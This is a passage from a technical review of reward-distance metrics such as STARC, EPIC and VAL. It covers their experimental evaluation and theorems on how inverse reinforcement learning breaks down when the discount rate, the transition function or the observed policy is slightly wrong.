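The first test used environments small enough for exact calculation, with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount rate of 0.95. For each state and action, a random procedure made about five next states likely and gave the others a probability of roughly one in ten billion, so about 84% of transitions were practically impossible.

Each reward started as 4,096 independent draws from a normal distribution. With 20% probability, the procedure set every entry below 3 to zero, leaving only five or six non-zero entries. It also rescaled some rewards, added a constant to some, and applied random potential shaping to half.

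Two rewards drawn in this way are nearly always close to orthogonal, so the distances between such pairs would all be about the same. To get a range of distances, Skalse and colleagues moved from the first reward to the second in 16 equal steps and compared the first reward with the result of each step. With 192 environments and 16 starting pairs in each, this makes 49,152 comparisons. These come from only 3,072 starting pairs, so they are far from independent.

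For every comparison, they found the best policy for each reward and measured how much worse the other reward's best policy scores on it, as a fraction of the range of scores. The regret is the average of these two losses. The appendix takes the bottom of one range from the worst policy for the second starting reward, not for the reward under comparison, which may be a mistake in the description. The scores came from simulated runs, one from each starting state, so the measured regret contains some noise.

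They then calculated how well each distance correlates with this regret. They combined six ways of canonicalizing with different norms for the normalization and the distance. The norms were L1, L2, L∞ and versions of these that weight each transition by its probability. They also tried skipping the normalization. They counted 223 distances, including the measured regret itself.

| Canonicalization | L2 for both steps | L1 for both steps | Range over all normalized versions |
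|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.618 | 0.597 | −0.05 to 0.63 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.05 to 0.83 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.10 to 0.86 |
| minimal, potential-only | 0.778 | 0.815 | 0.49 to 0.82 |
| VAL without averaging | 0.782 | 0.800 | −0.04 to 0.88 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.71 to 0.87 |

VAL without averaging shapes the reward with V^π but doesn't average over next states, so it is a potential-only canonicalization. VAL is the only entry that also removes S'-redistribution, so only VAL gives STARC metrics. It scores higher than EPIC in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms. One exception skips normalization, which makes both distances perform badly. In the other, EPIC scores 0.806 and VAL 0.783.

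### What produced the difference

With L2 throughout, the four methods that target only potential shaping score between 0.778 and 0.782, although they choose their potentials in different ways. The environments probably explain this. About half of the 32 states are one step away from any given state, so the starting state soon has little effect on where a program that acts at random ends up, and all states have similar values. Once the random shaping is removed, the choice of potential makes little difference. VAL's extra 0.07 or so therefore comes almost entirely from averaging over next states. The test provides little evidence about which potential works best in an environment where some states are much better than others.

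The test also understated the problem with distances that count impossible transitions. Each step from the first reward to the second changes all 4,096 entries in proportion, so the entries on impossible transitions diverge at about the same rate as the rest, and a distance dominated by them still roughly tracks the difference on possible transitions. A learned reward can match the true reward on every possible transition and be arbitrary elsewhere, like A + 1000X or the noisy reward that Wulfe and colleagues built to test EPIC. The random procedure never produces such a pair, and VAL's advantage would probably be larger if it did.

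VAL without averaging gets the highest score, 0.876, with L1 for the normalization and probability-weighted L1 for the distance. Full VAL scores 0.873 with the same norms, a difference small enough to be chance. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the weighting removes much of the S'-redistribution, because it almost deletes impossible transitions and shrinks unlikely ones. It can't remove all of it, because reward can still move between two likely next states, so the distance without averaging has neither of the STARC guarantees.

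Using weighted norms in only one of the two steps can nearly eliminate the correlation with regret. VAL without averaging scores −0.035 when the normalization uses weighted L1 and the distance uses plain L1. The sparse rewards are probably the cause. In about four out of ten of them, every non-zero entry is on a practically impossible transition, so the weighted norm is almost zero. Dividing by it produces very large entries, which the plain L1 distance counts in full, and a few extremely large distances are enough to ruin a correlation. EPIC scores 0.749 with the same norms because its averages spread some of the reward from impossible transitions onto possible ones, which keeps the weighted norm away from zero.

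Full VAL can't fail like this because its outputs are the same for every next state. For the same reason, weighting L1 or L2 by transition probabilities only multiplies the norm of a VAL output by a constant, so several of the VAL distances in the test are the same distance. Skalse and colleagues point out that eight of the ten best distances use VAL. Four of these score 0.873 and the other four score 0.870, and the eight amount to only two distances.

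All the normalized VAL distances are equivalent up to constants, yet their correlations with regret range from 0.71 to 0.87. The choice of norm can matter more than the choice between VAL and EPIC. For example, EPIC with weighted L1 norms has a correlation of 0.830, while VAL with L∞ for both steps has 0.756. L1 was the best plain norm for VAL in this test, but Skalse and colleagues call their experiments "indicative, but not conclusive" about which STARC metrics work best. They didn't try the range of J as a norm, and they left out the true minimal canonicalization because it takes too much computation.

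### The regret in the test is weaker than the regret in the theorems

The soundness and completeness theorems concern the worst switch the learned reward permits between any two policies. The experiment measured only the loss from using the other reward's best policy. For A and B, which share a best policy, the measured regret would be zero. VAL correctly places them far apart, but the experiment would count this as an error.

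The correlations test whether a STARC distance also predicts the kind of regret in EPIC's own bound, and VAL did better than EPIC on that measure. They are not evidence for or against the theorems, which could have been checked directly because linear programming can compute the worst-case regret exactly for 32 states.

A correlation of 0.87 also allows large errors on individual pairs of rewards. Regret between best policies is often exactly zero for rewards that differ slightly, and it jumps when the best policy changes, so no smooth distance can follow it closely.

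### A robot arm with known answers

The second test used Reacher, the simulated robot arm, whose state has 11 numbers and whose action has two. The true reward is minus the distance from the fingertip to a target, minus the sum of the squared action values. Skalse and colleagues estimated the VAL distance between this reward and four others, using the uniform policy and the L2 norm. They trained no policies on these rewards and measured no regret, because they were testing whether the estimates matched what the rewards' construction implies.

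The distance d here is the full L2 distance, which runs from 0 to 2. For two vectors of length 1, d² = 2 − 2ρ, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between them (the same as their correlation if both average to zero), so ρ = 1 − d²/2.

| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance | Implied ρ | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| potential-shaped copy | 0.897 | 0.60 | 0 |
| second target added | 1.257 | 0.21 | probably 0.2 or less |
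| random | 1.378 | 0.05 | about 1.41 |
| negated | 1.706 | −0.46 | 2 |

The estimates are in the right order, but their values are far off. The shaped copy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, so ρ should be 1, but the estimate is 0.60, which would normally suggest two substantially different goals.

The second-target reward equals the true reward minus 0.2 times the distance to the second target. Canonicalization is linear, so the reward's canonical form equals the true reward's canonical form minus 0.2 times the canonical form of the distance term. If the canonical forms of the true reward and the distance term have similar lengths, the angle between the true reward and the second-target reward is at most about 11.5 degrees, which corresponds to a true STARC distance of at most 0.2. The estimate of 1.257 is much closer to the result for a random reward.

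### How errors in the values become distance

If the network's value for state s is wrong by e(s), the estimated VAL output changes by γe(s') − e(s), which is a potential-shaping term. The output still ranks all policies correctly, but it is no longer the standard member of its class. Skalse and colleagues trained a value network for each reward, so two equivalent rewards can be mapped to different members of the same class, with a nonzero distance between them.

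In the two-state example, an error in one value estimate is enough to separate two equivalent rewards, A and its shaped version. Under the uniform policy, the shaped version has the values 1/4 and −5/4. If a network estimates the second value as −3/4, the outputs on the four possible transitions become −0.125, 0.375, 0.375 and −1.125, when they should be −0.125, 0.125, 0.625 and −0.625. If the values for A itself are exact, the L2 distance between the two rewards is 0.47 instead of 0.

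Reacher's discount rate of 0.99 makes the problem worse, because values add up the rewards of about a hundred steps, while VAL outputs measure the effect of one action. If action values range from −1 to 1, random actions incur an average penalty of 2/3 per step, which adds about −67 to every state's value. The penalty for a single action typically differs from its average by only about 0.4, so a network accurate to within 1% can still have errors larger than that. An error e that is the same in every state does little harm, since only 1% of it remains in γe(s') − e(s), but differences in error between neighbouring states remain almost in full.

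Unrelated errors in the two vectors make both longer without making them more alike, so ρ shrinks towards zero and the distance moves towards √2, about 1.41. If noise makes up the same share of each vector's squared length, a drop in ρ from 1 to 0.60 means that share is 40%. This account of the errors describes the results better than that of Skalse and colleagues, who attribute the inflated distances to summing absolute values, which makes all noise positive. Their explanation fits the shaped copy but not the negated reward, whose estimated distance is too small.

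This makes the absolute numbers unusable in a regret bound, and a threshold such as "safe below 0.3" would be meaningless. Skalse and colleagues consider the noise acceptable for ranking rewards, but that holds only if it affects all of them about equally, and here it apparently didn't. The distances of the shaped copy and the second-target reward from the true reward should differ by at most about 0.2, but the estimates differ by 0.36. A reward with a hard-to-learn value function can look worse than one that is further from the intended goal. The paper also reports only one estimate for each reward and doesn't indicate how much it would vary if the networks were retrained.

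A fairly simple way to estimate the noise is to train two value networks for the same reward from different random starts and calculate the distance between the two outputs, which would be zero without noise. The appendix describes another reward that could have served the same purpose. It equals the true reward on real transitions and is random on all others. Since the sampling included only real transitions, any distance between this reward and the true one would have come from the value networks. The results include no distance for this reward or for another one in the appendix that has a differently shaped peak around the same target.

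Learning the values with least-squares temporal-difference learning would eliminate part of the error. This method fits V^π as a weighted sum of fixed features by solving one set of linear equations, and its estimates are linear in the reward. If the potential is also a weighted sum of the features, shaping lowers the estimated value of each state by exactly Φ(s). The shaping then cancels even when the estimated values are wrong, provided both rewards use the same samples. In Reacher, the random potential was a weighted sum of the 11 state coordinates plus a constant, so if the features had included the coordinates and a constant, the shaped copy would have had an estimated distance of exactly zero.

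### Few uses on learned rewards

Every reward in the two tests was random or written by hand. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to report a STARC or VAL distance for a reward learned from data, including the reward models used to train language models. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an early application, measures the distance between a true reward and a proxy by the angle between their projections, which is a STARC metric. It examines when optimizing the proxy first raises the true score and then lowers it, and finds that the true and proxy scores almost always rise together at first if the angle is below 90 degrees.

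More recent papers tend to cite STARC without calculating it. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes to measure how agent-like a system is by the VAL distance between its implied reward and that of an ideal agent, but gives only the formula. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) mentions distances between rewards as one way to score a guess about someone's preferences, but its theorems use plain norms and policy comparisons instead. The paper also sets γ to 1, where the discounted theory behind STARC doesn't apply.

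*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* describes VAL's advantage over EPIC and DARD as marginal and leaves VAL out of its experiments because of the computation it requires. Those experiments range from grid worlds to StarCraft II and hospital records, and would have tested VAL on much more varied problems than random environments do.

Researchers who calculate a distance still usually use EPIC. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses it to compare the true reward with rewards that a vision-language model assigns to images, and finds lower distances after fine-tuning in every environment tested. EPIC also captures differences that don't affect optimal behaviour, as A and A + 10X show, although the paper says it doesn't. Some of the improvement could therefore be on those differences.

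*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) also uses EPIC. It studies systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, trains a policy on it and revises the code. Later revisions help less, probably because they mainly tune the weights of existing terms, and the paper presents an analysis of EPIC distances as further evidence for this. But a small STARC distance might not predict success here. Each policy trains for a limited number of steps, so the outcome depends on both which policies the reward ranks highest and how quickly the policy learns from it. In one round, eight generated rewards for pressing a button led to success rates from 0% to 89% after a million steps. Potential shaping can greatly change learning speed, but every STARC metric ignores it by design.

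*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses a simpler comparison, checking how similarly the learned and true rewards rank a set of trajectories. This requires neither training a policy nor computing a value function. But when actions have random outcomes, S'-redistribution can reorder individual trajectories without changing any policy's expected score, so the check can penalize harmless differences.

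*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) correlates the raw rewards that two methods learned from the same people. The average correlation was about 0.75 for 52 participants in a pedestrian task and 0.857 for 47 in a highway task. Shaping could lower these correlations even if the two rewards were equivalent. But the study also reports correlations between repeated runs of the same method, which were 0.80 to 0.85 in the pedestrian task and 0.83 to 0.88 in the highway task. Rewards from the two methods therefore correlate about as strongly as rewards from repeated runs of the same method. The Reacher results lack such a baseline.

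For language models, VAL would be easier to calculate than usual. A typical reward model gives one score to a complete response, so the prompt can serve as the state and the response as the action. The episode then ends, leaving no future reward to estimate, and V^π for a prompt is the average score of responses sampled from a fixed model. VAL subtracts this average from each response's score. Two reward models that differ only by a bonus for certain prompts would then have a distance of zero, which is correct because no response can change the prompt. With so many possible prompts, the regret bound would be useless, because its constant grows at least as fast as the square root of their number, as in the environment whose starting states the program can never leave. It is an open empirical question whether the distance would still predict which reward model trains the better language model.

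## When the discount rate or the transition probabilities are wrong

A canonicalization function is defined for one discount rate γ and one transition function τ. It does not remove shaping computed with a different γ or redistribution computed with a different τ.

### One shaping term at two discount rates

Let F be the shaping term for γ = 1/2 with Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 1. In the two-state example, F is 0 for staying in state 1, 1/2 for going from state 1 to state 2, −1/2 for staying in state 2, and −1 for going from state 2 to state 1. At γ = 1/2 every policy has the same value under F, so adding any multiple of F to reward A leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

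At γ = 0.9 this is no longer true. Suppose the program starts in state 1. Staying there earns 0. Going to state 2 and staying there earns 1/2 for the first step and −1/2 for every later one, which adds up to

1/2 − 0.9 × (1/2)/(1 − 0.9) = −4.

To see where the −4 comes from, split F into two parts:

½Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [0.9Φ(s') − Φ(s)] − 0.4Φ(s').

The part in brackets is potential shaping for γ = 0.9, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The rest is a penalty of 0.4 for every move that ends in state 2, which is −0.4 times reward B. Going to state 2 and staying there incurs this penalty on every move, for a discounted total of 10 × −0.4 = −4.

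The table compares A + MF with A − MF for several values of M, using the minimal L2 metric. The last two columns give the score of go/stay at γ = 0.9 when the program starts in state 1. Never leaving state 1 scores 0 under all these rewards.

| M | Distance at γ = 0.5 | Distance at γ = 0.9 | Go/stay under A + MF | Go/stay under A − MF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.210 | 5 | 13 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.922 | −11 | 29 |
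| 10 | 0 | 0.985 | −31 | 49 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.9999 | −391 | 409 |

The distance can be large even when the two discount rates are close. At γ = 0.51, F is equivalent to −0.01B, so M has to be 400 instead of 10 to give B the same weight, and the distance is then about 0.99.

### The same problem with transition probabilities

Reward X, which equals 1 on the impossible transition (1, stay, 2), does the same for τ. In the original environment, A + 1000X and A − 1000X are at distance 0. If attempts to stay in state 1 lead to state 2 one time in a hundred, the distance becomes 0.995.

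*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* gives a less artificial example, a grid whose edges wrap around. On a slippery version of the grid, an attempt to move right leads right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other three directions work the same way. On the ordinary version, every move goes in the chosen direction. Two rewards can be equivalent on the slippery grid and opposite on the ordinary one. For instance, suppose the first reward is 1 for any move with a rightward component, while the second is −1 for a move straight to the right and 2 for a diagonal move to the right. Each reward has the opposite sign for the corresponding move to the left. On the slippery grid, an attempt to go right has an average reward of 1 in both cases, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. On the ordinary grid, the first reward is highest for going right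 and the second is highest for going left.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

These examples matter most for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from someone's behaviour. It needs a behavioural model, a function f that gives the policy to expect from a person with a given reward. The three most common models assume that the person acts optimally, is Boltzmann-rational, or maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness in their choices (maximal causal entropy). Real people follow some other function g. The learner observes the policy that g produces from the true reward and looks for a reward from which f would produce the same policy.

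*Quantifying the Sensitivity* calls f ε-robust to misspecification with g if the inferred reward is always within a distance ε of the true one. The definition also requires that f and g differ, that f can produce every policy g produces, and that any two rewards for which f produces the same policy are within ε of each other. The last condition excludes cases where f meets the error bound only because g never produces the policies that f maps from widely different rewards.

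The optimality model fails this last condition for small ε. In the two-state example, A and B have the same best policy but are 0.315 apart, so the model isn't ε-robust to anything for ε below 0.315.

### Wrong discount rate or transition function

All three models ignore potential shaping at their own discount rate and S'-redistribution under their own transition function. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* proves two theorems about models with these properties, using the minimal L2 metric:

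- If f ignores potential shaping, then f with discount rate γ₁ is not ε-robust to misspecification with f at a different rate γ₂, for any ε below 0.5. This holds in every environment where actions affect transitions, whatever discount rate the metric uses.
- If f ignores S'-redistribution, then f with transition function τ₁ is not ε-robust to misspecification with f under a different τ₂, for any ε below 0.5. This holds whatever transition function the metric uses, even if τ₁ and τ₂ differ for only one action in one state.

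Both theorems hold however small the error in γ or τ is. This was a surprise because Skalse and Abate, who had shown in their 2023 paper that a wrong γ or τ can prevent the learner from identifying the best policies exactly, had assumed that a nearly correct value would give a similar ranking of policies.

The reward F illustrates the proof. Suppose the metric uses γ = 0.9 and the person discounts at 1/2. A person with reward F behaves like a person with reward −F, because both rewards are trivial at γ = 1/2. But at γ = 0.9, the distance between F and −F is 1, so by the triangle inequality, whatever reward the learner infers is at least 0.5 from one of them. If the learner's model discounts at 1/2 instead, it predicts the same behaviour for F and −F, so it fails for every ε below 1. When γ₁ and γ₂ differ, at least one of them differs from the metric's rate, so one of these two arguments always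 applies.

The threshold of 0.5 is lower than necessary. For the Boltzmann-rational model, the first argument also extends to every ε below 1. Any policy that gives every action a positive probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward, at any discount rate. Take the policy that the learner's model predicts for F at γ = 0.9. A person who discounts at 1/2 would follow this policy under some reward R, and also under R − MF for any M. The learner infers F or an equivalent reward, while the true reward R − MF gets closer to the opposite of F as M grows.

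It is hard to get γ exactly right. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, and researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily. Evidence also suggests that people discount hyperbolically, in which case no single γ describes them. *Quantifying the Sensitivity* left open whether a similar theorem holds for such people, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies what their behaviour can reveal about their rewards.

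### Errors the models tolerate

Some errors are harmless. The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates any error in its temperature, the parameter that sets how random the choices are, because a wrong temperature only rescales the inferred reward. More generally, it is ε-robust exactly when the person acts as the model predicts for a reward close to their true one. Apart from changes that preserve the ranking of policies, the true reward R may change by an L2 distance of at most

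sin(2 arcsin ε) × the length of c(R).

For ε = 0.1, this is about 20% of the length of c(R). The conference paper has arcsin(ε/2) in this formula, which does not account for the factor of one half in the metric. The longer paper by Skalse and Abate corrects this error.

The minimal form suits this proof because, as an orthogonal projection, it never lengthens the difference between two rewards. If R changes by at most sin θ times the length of c(R), the new canonical reward lies in a ball of that radius around c(R). A line from the origin that just touches the ball makes an angle θ with c(R), so the angle between the old and new canonical rewards is at most θ. The distance between the rewards is therefore at most sin(θ/2), which equals ε when θ = 2 arcsin ε. Value-adjusted levelling can lengthen differences, so the same argument would need an extra constant that depends on the policy.

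### Small errors in the observed policy

A learner usually estimates the person's policy from a limited number of observations, so small errors are inevitable. *Quantifying the Sensitivity* proves that if a behavioural model f depends continuously on the reward, f is not ε-robust to all errors of size δ, for any ε below 1 and any positive δ. The Boltzmann-rational and causal entropy models are continuous, so the result applies to both.

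The proof uses the pair of rewards from the discussion of minimal canonicalization, a tiny reward and its opposite with the same large shaping term added to both. These rewards lead to two nearly identical policies. A function g that swaps these policies and otherwise agrees with f makes only a tiny error in each policy, but it leads the learner to the opposite of the true reward.

This result is less alarming than the ones about γ and τ. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the pair describes people who hardly care what happens and therefore act almost at random, so a small error can unsurprisingly reverse the conclusion about what they want. Fixing the length of c(R) excludes such people, unlike fixing the length of R. If the length of c(R) lies between two known positive bounds and the temperature is known, small enough errors in a Boltzmann-rational policy lead only to small errors in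 the inferred reward. The learner then has to know roughly how strong the person's preferences are, which it can't infer from behaviour alone if the temperature is unknown.

### Transfer to a new environment

Someone may also use a correct behavioural model and unlimited data to learn a reward in one environment, then use that reward in another. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate consider all the rewards that explain a given policy in the training environment. If the model ignores S'-redistribution and the new environment has a different τ, this set of rewards has a diameter of 1 under the new environment's metric, whatever the policy. The same holds for a model that ignores potential shaping when γ changes, if actions affect transitions. Two rewards at distance 0 in the training environment can therefore be almost any distance apart in the new one.

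How often this causes trouble depends on the true reward and on how the learner chooses between rewards that fit equally well. Suppose the true reward is A, the person and the model both discount at 1/2, and the learner picks the shortest reward that fits, which is the minimal form of A. At γ = 0.9 this reward is equivalent to A − 0.08B, and its distance from A is only 0.02. But if the true reward is A + 10F, the behaviour is the same, so the learner picks the same reward, and its distance from the true reward is 0.91. Telling the two cases apart requires prior knowledge about which rewards are plausible.

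Skalse and Abate discuss using such knowledge to restrict the set of possible rewards. For instance, two different rewards that depend only on state and action cannot differ by S'-redistribution alone. However, shaping combined with averaging over next states still produces rewards that depend only on state and action, and the average depends on τ. Let G be the reward that depends only on state and action and has the same four values as F. G is trivial in the original environment at γ = 1/2. If staying in state 1 fails one time in a hundred, G becomes equivalent to a penalty of 0.005 for each attempt to stay there, and a large multiple of G can again outweigh A.

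Another restricted set contains only rewards that are non-zero on a single transition. No two rewards in this set differ by potential shaping. Skalse and Abate (2023) say that the discount rate does not affect which policies are optimal for these rewards, but it can when actions have random outcomes. Suppose one route reaches the rewarded transition after one step with probability 1/2 and otherwise never reaches it, while another always reaches it after three steps. The risky route is better at γ = 1/2 (0.25 against 0.125), and the safe one is better at γ = 0.9 (0.729 against 0.45).

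### Measuring the distance where the program will run

Skalse and colleagues advise using the transition function of the environment where the program will run, and the same advice applies to the discount rate. With γ = 0.9, the distance between A + 10F and A − 10F is 0.985, which is an appropriate warning if the program will use that discount rate. If the program might run in any of several environments, one can compute the distance in each and take the largest. A small result then bounds the regret in all of them, although the constant in the bound may differ between environments.

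This doesn't help a learner who has only seen behaviour in the training environment, because computing the distance requires the true reward, which is what the learner is trying to find.

For an entirely unknown environment, a stricter standard is that two rewards must agree on every comparison between probability distributions over paths from the same state. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards meet this standard exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and positive scaling. EPIC is invariant to both changes, so a potential-only canonicalization is the right choice here. The standard still assumes a fixed γ, and inverse reinforcement learning can't guarantee that a learned reward meets it, since behaviour in one environment leaves S'-redistribution undetermined.

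### Demonstrations in several environments

The transfer theorems assume that all the behaviour comes from one environment. Earlier work had shown that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different transition functions can resolve the ambiguity left by one. In the two-state example, if rewards depend only on state and action, adding demonstrations from the version where staying in state 1 fails one time in a hundred is enough in principle to determine the reward up to a constant added to every reward. But G is worth only −0.005 per attempt in the second environment, so measuring how much of G the true reward contains would take an enormous number of demonstrations.

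Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose the environments. Their learner first cycles through a fixed list of transition functions until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly requests demonstrations in the environment that would most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward. After n rounds, the largest loss in any listed environment shrinks in proportion to 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. This rate doesn't depend on the length of the list, but the bound on the first phase does. For unlisted environments, the same rate holds apart from an error that more data can't remove, because some parts of the reward may not affect behaviour in any listed environment. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an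 equally transferable reward.

The guarantee relies on the strong assumptions that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of states and actions, and that the expert maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness whose size the learner knows. If the expert departs from this model, Villin and colleagues show that the loss grows only in proportion to how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour. This is compatible with the theorem about small errors in the policy because Villin and colleagues measure the loss in the units of the true reward, while a STARC distance bounds the loss as a fraction of the reward's range. When that range is small, optimizing the reverse of the true reward loses very little in the reward's units but can lose the entire range.
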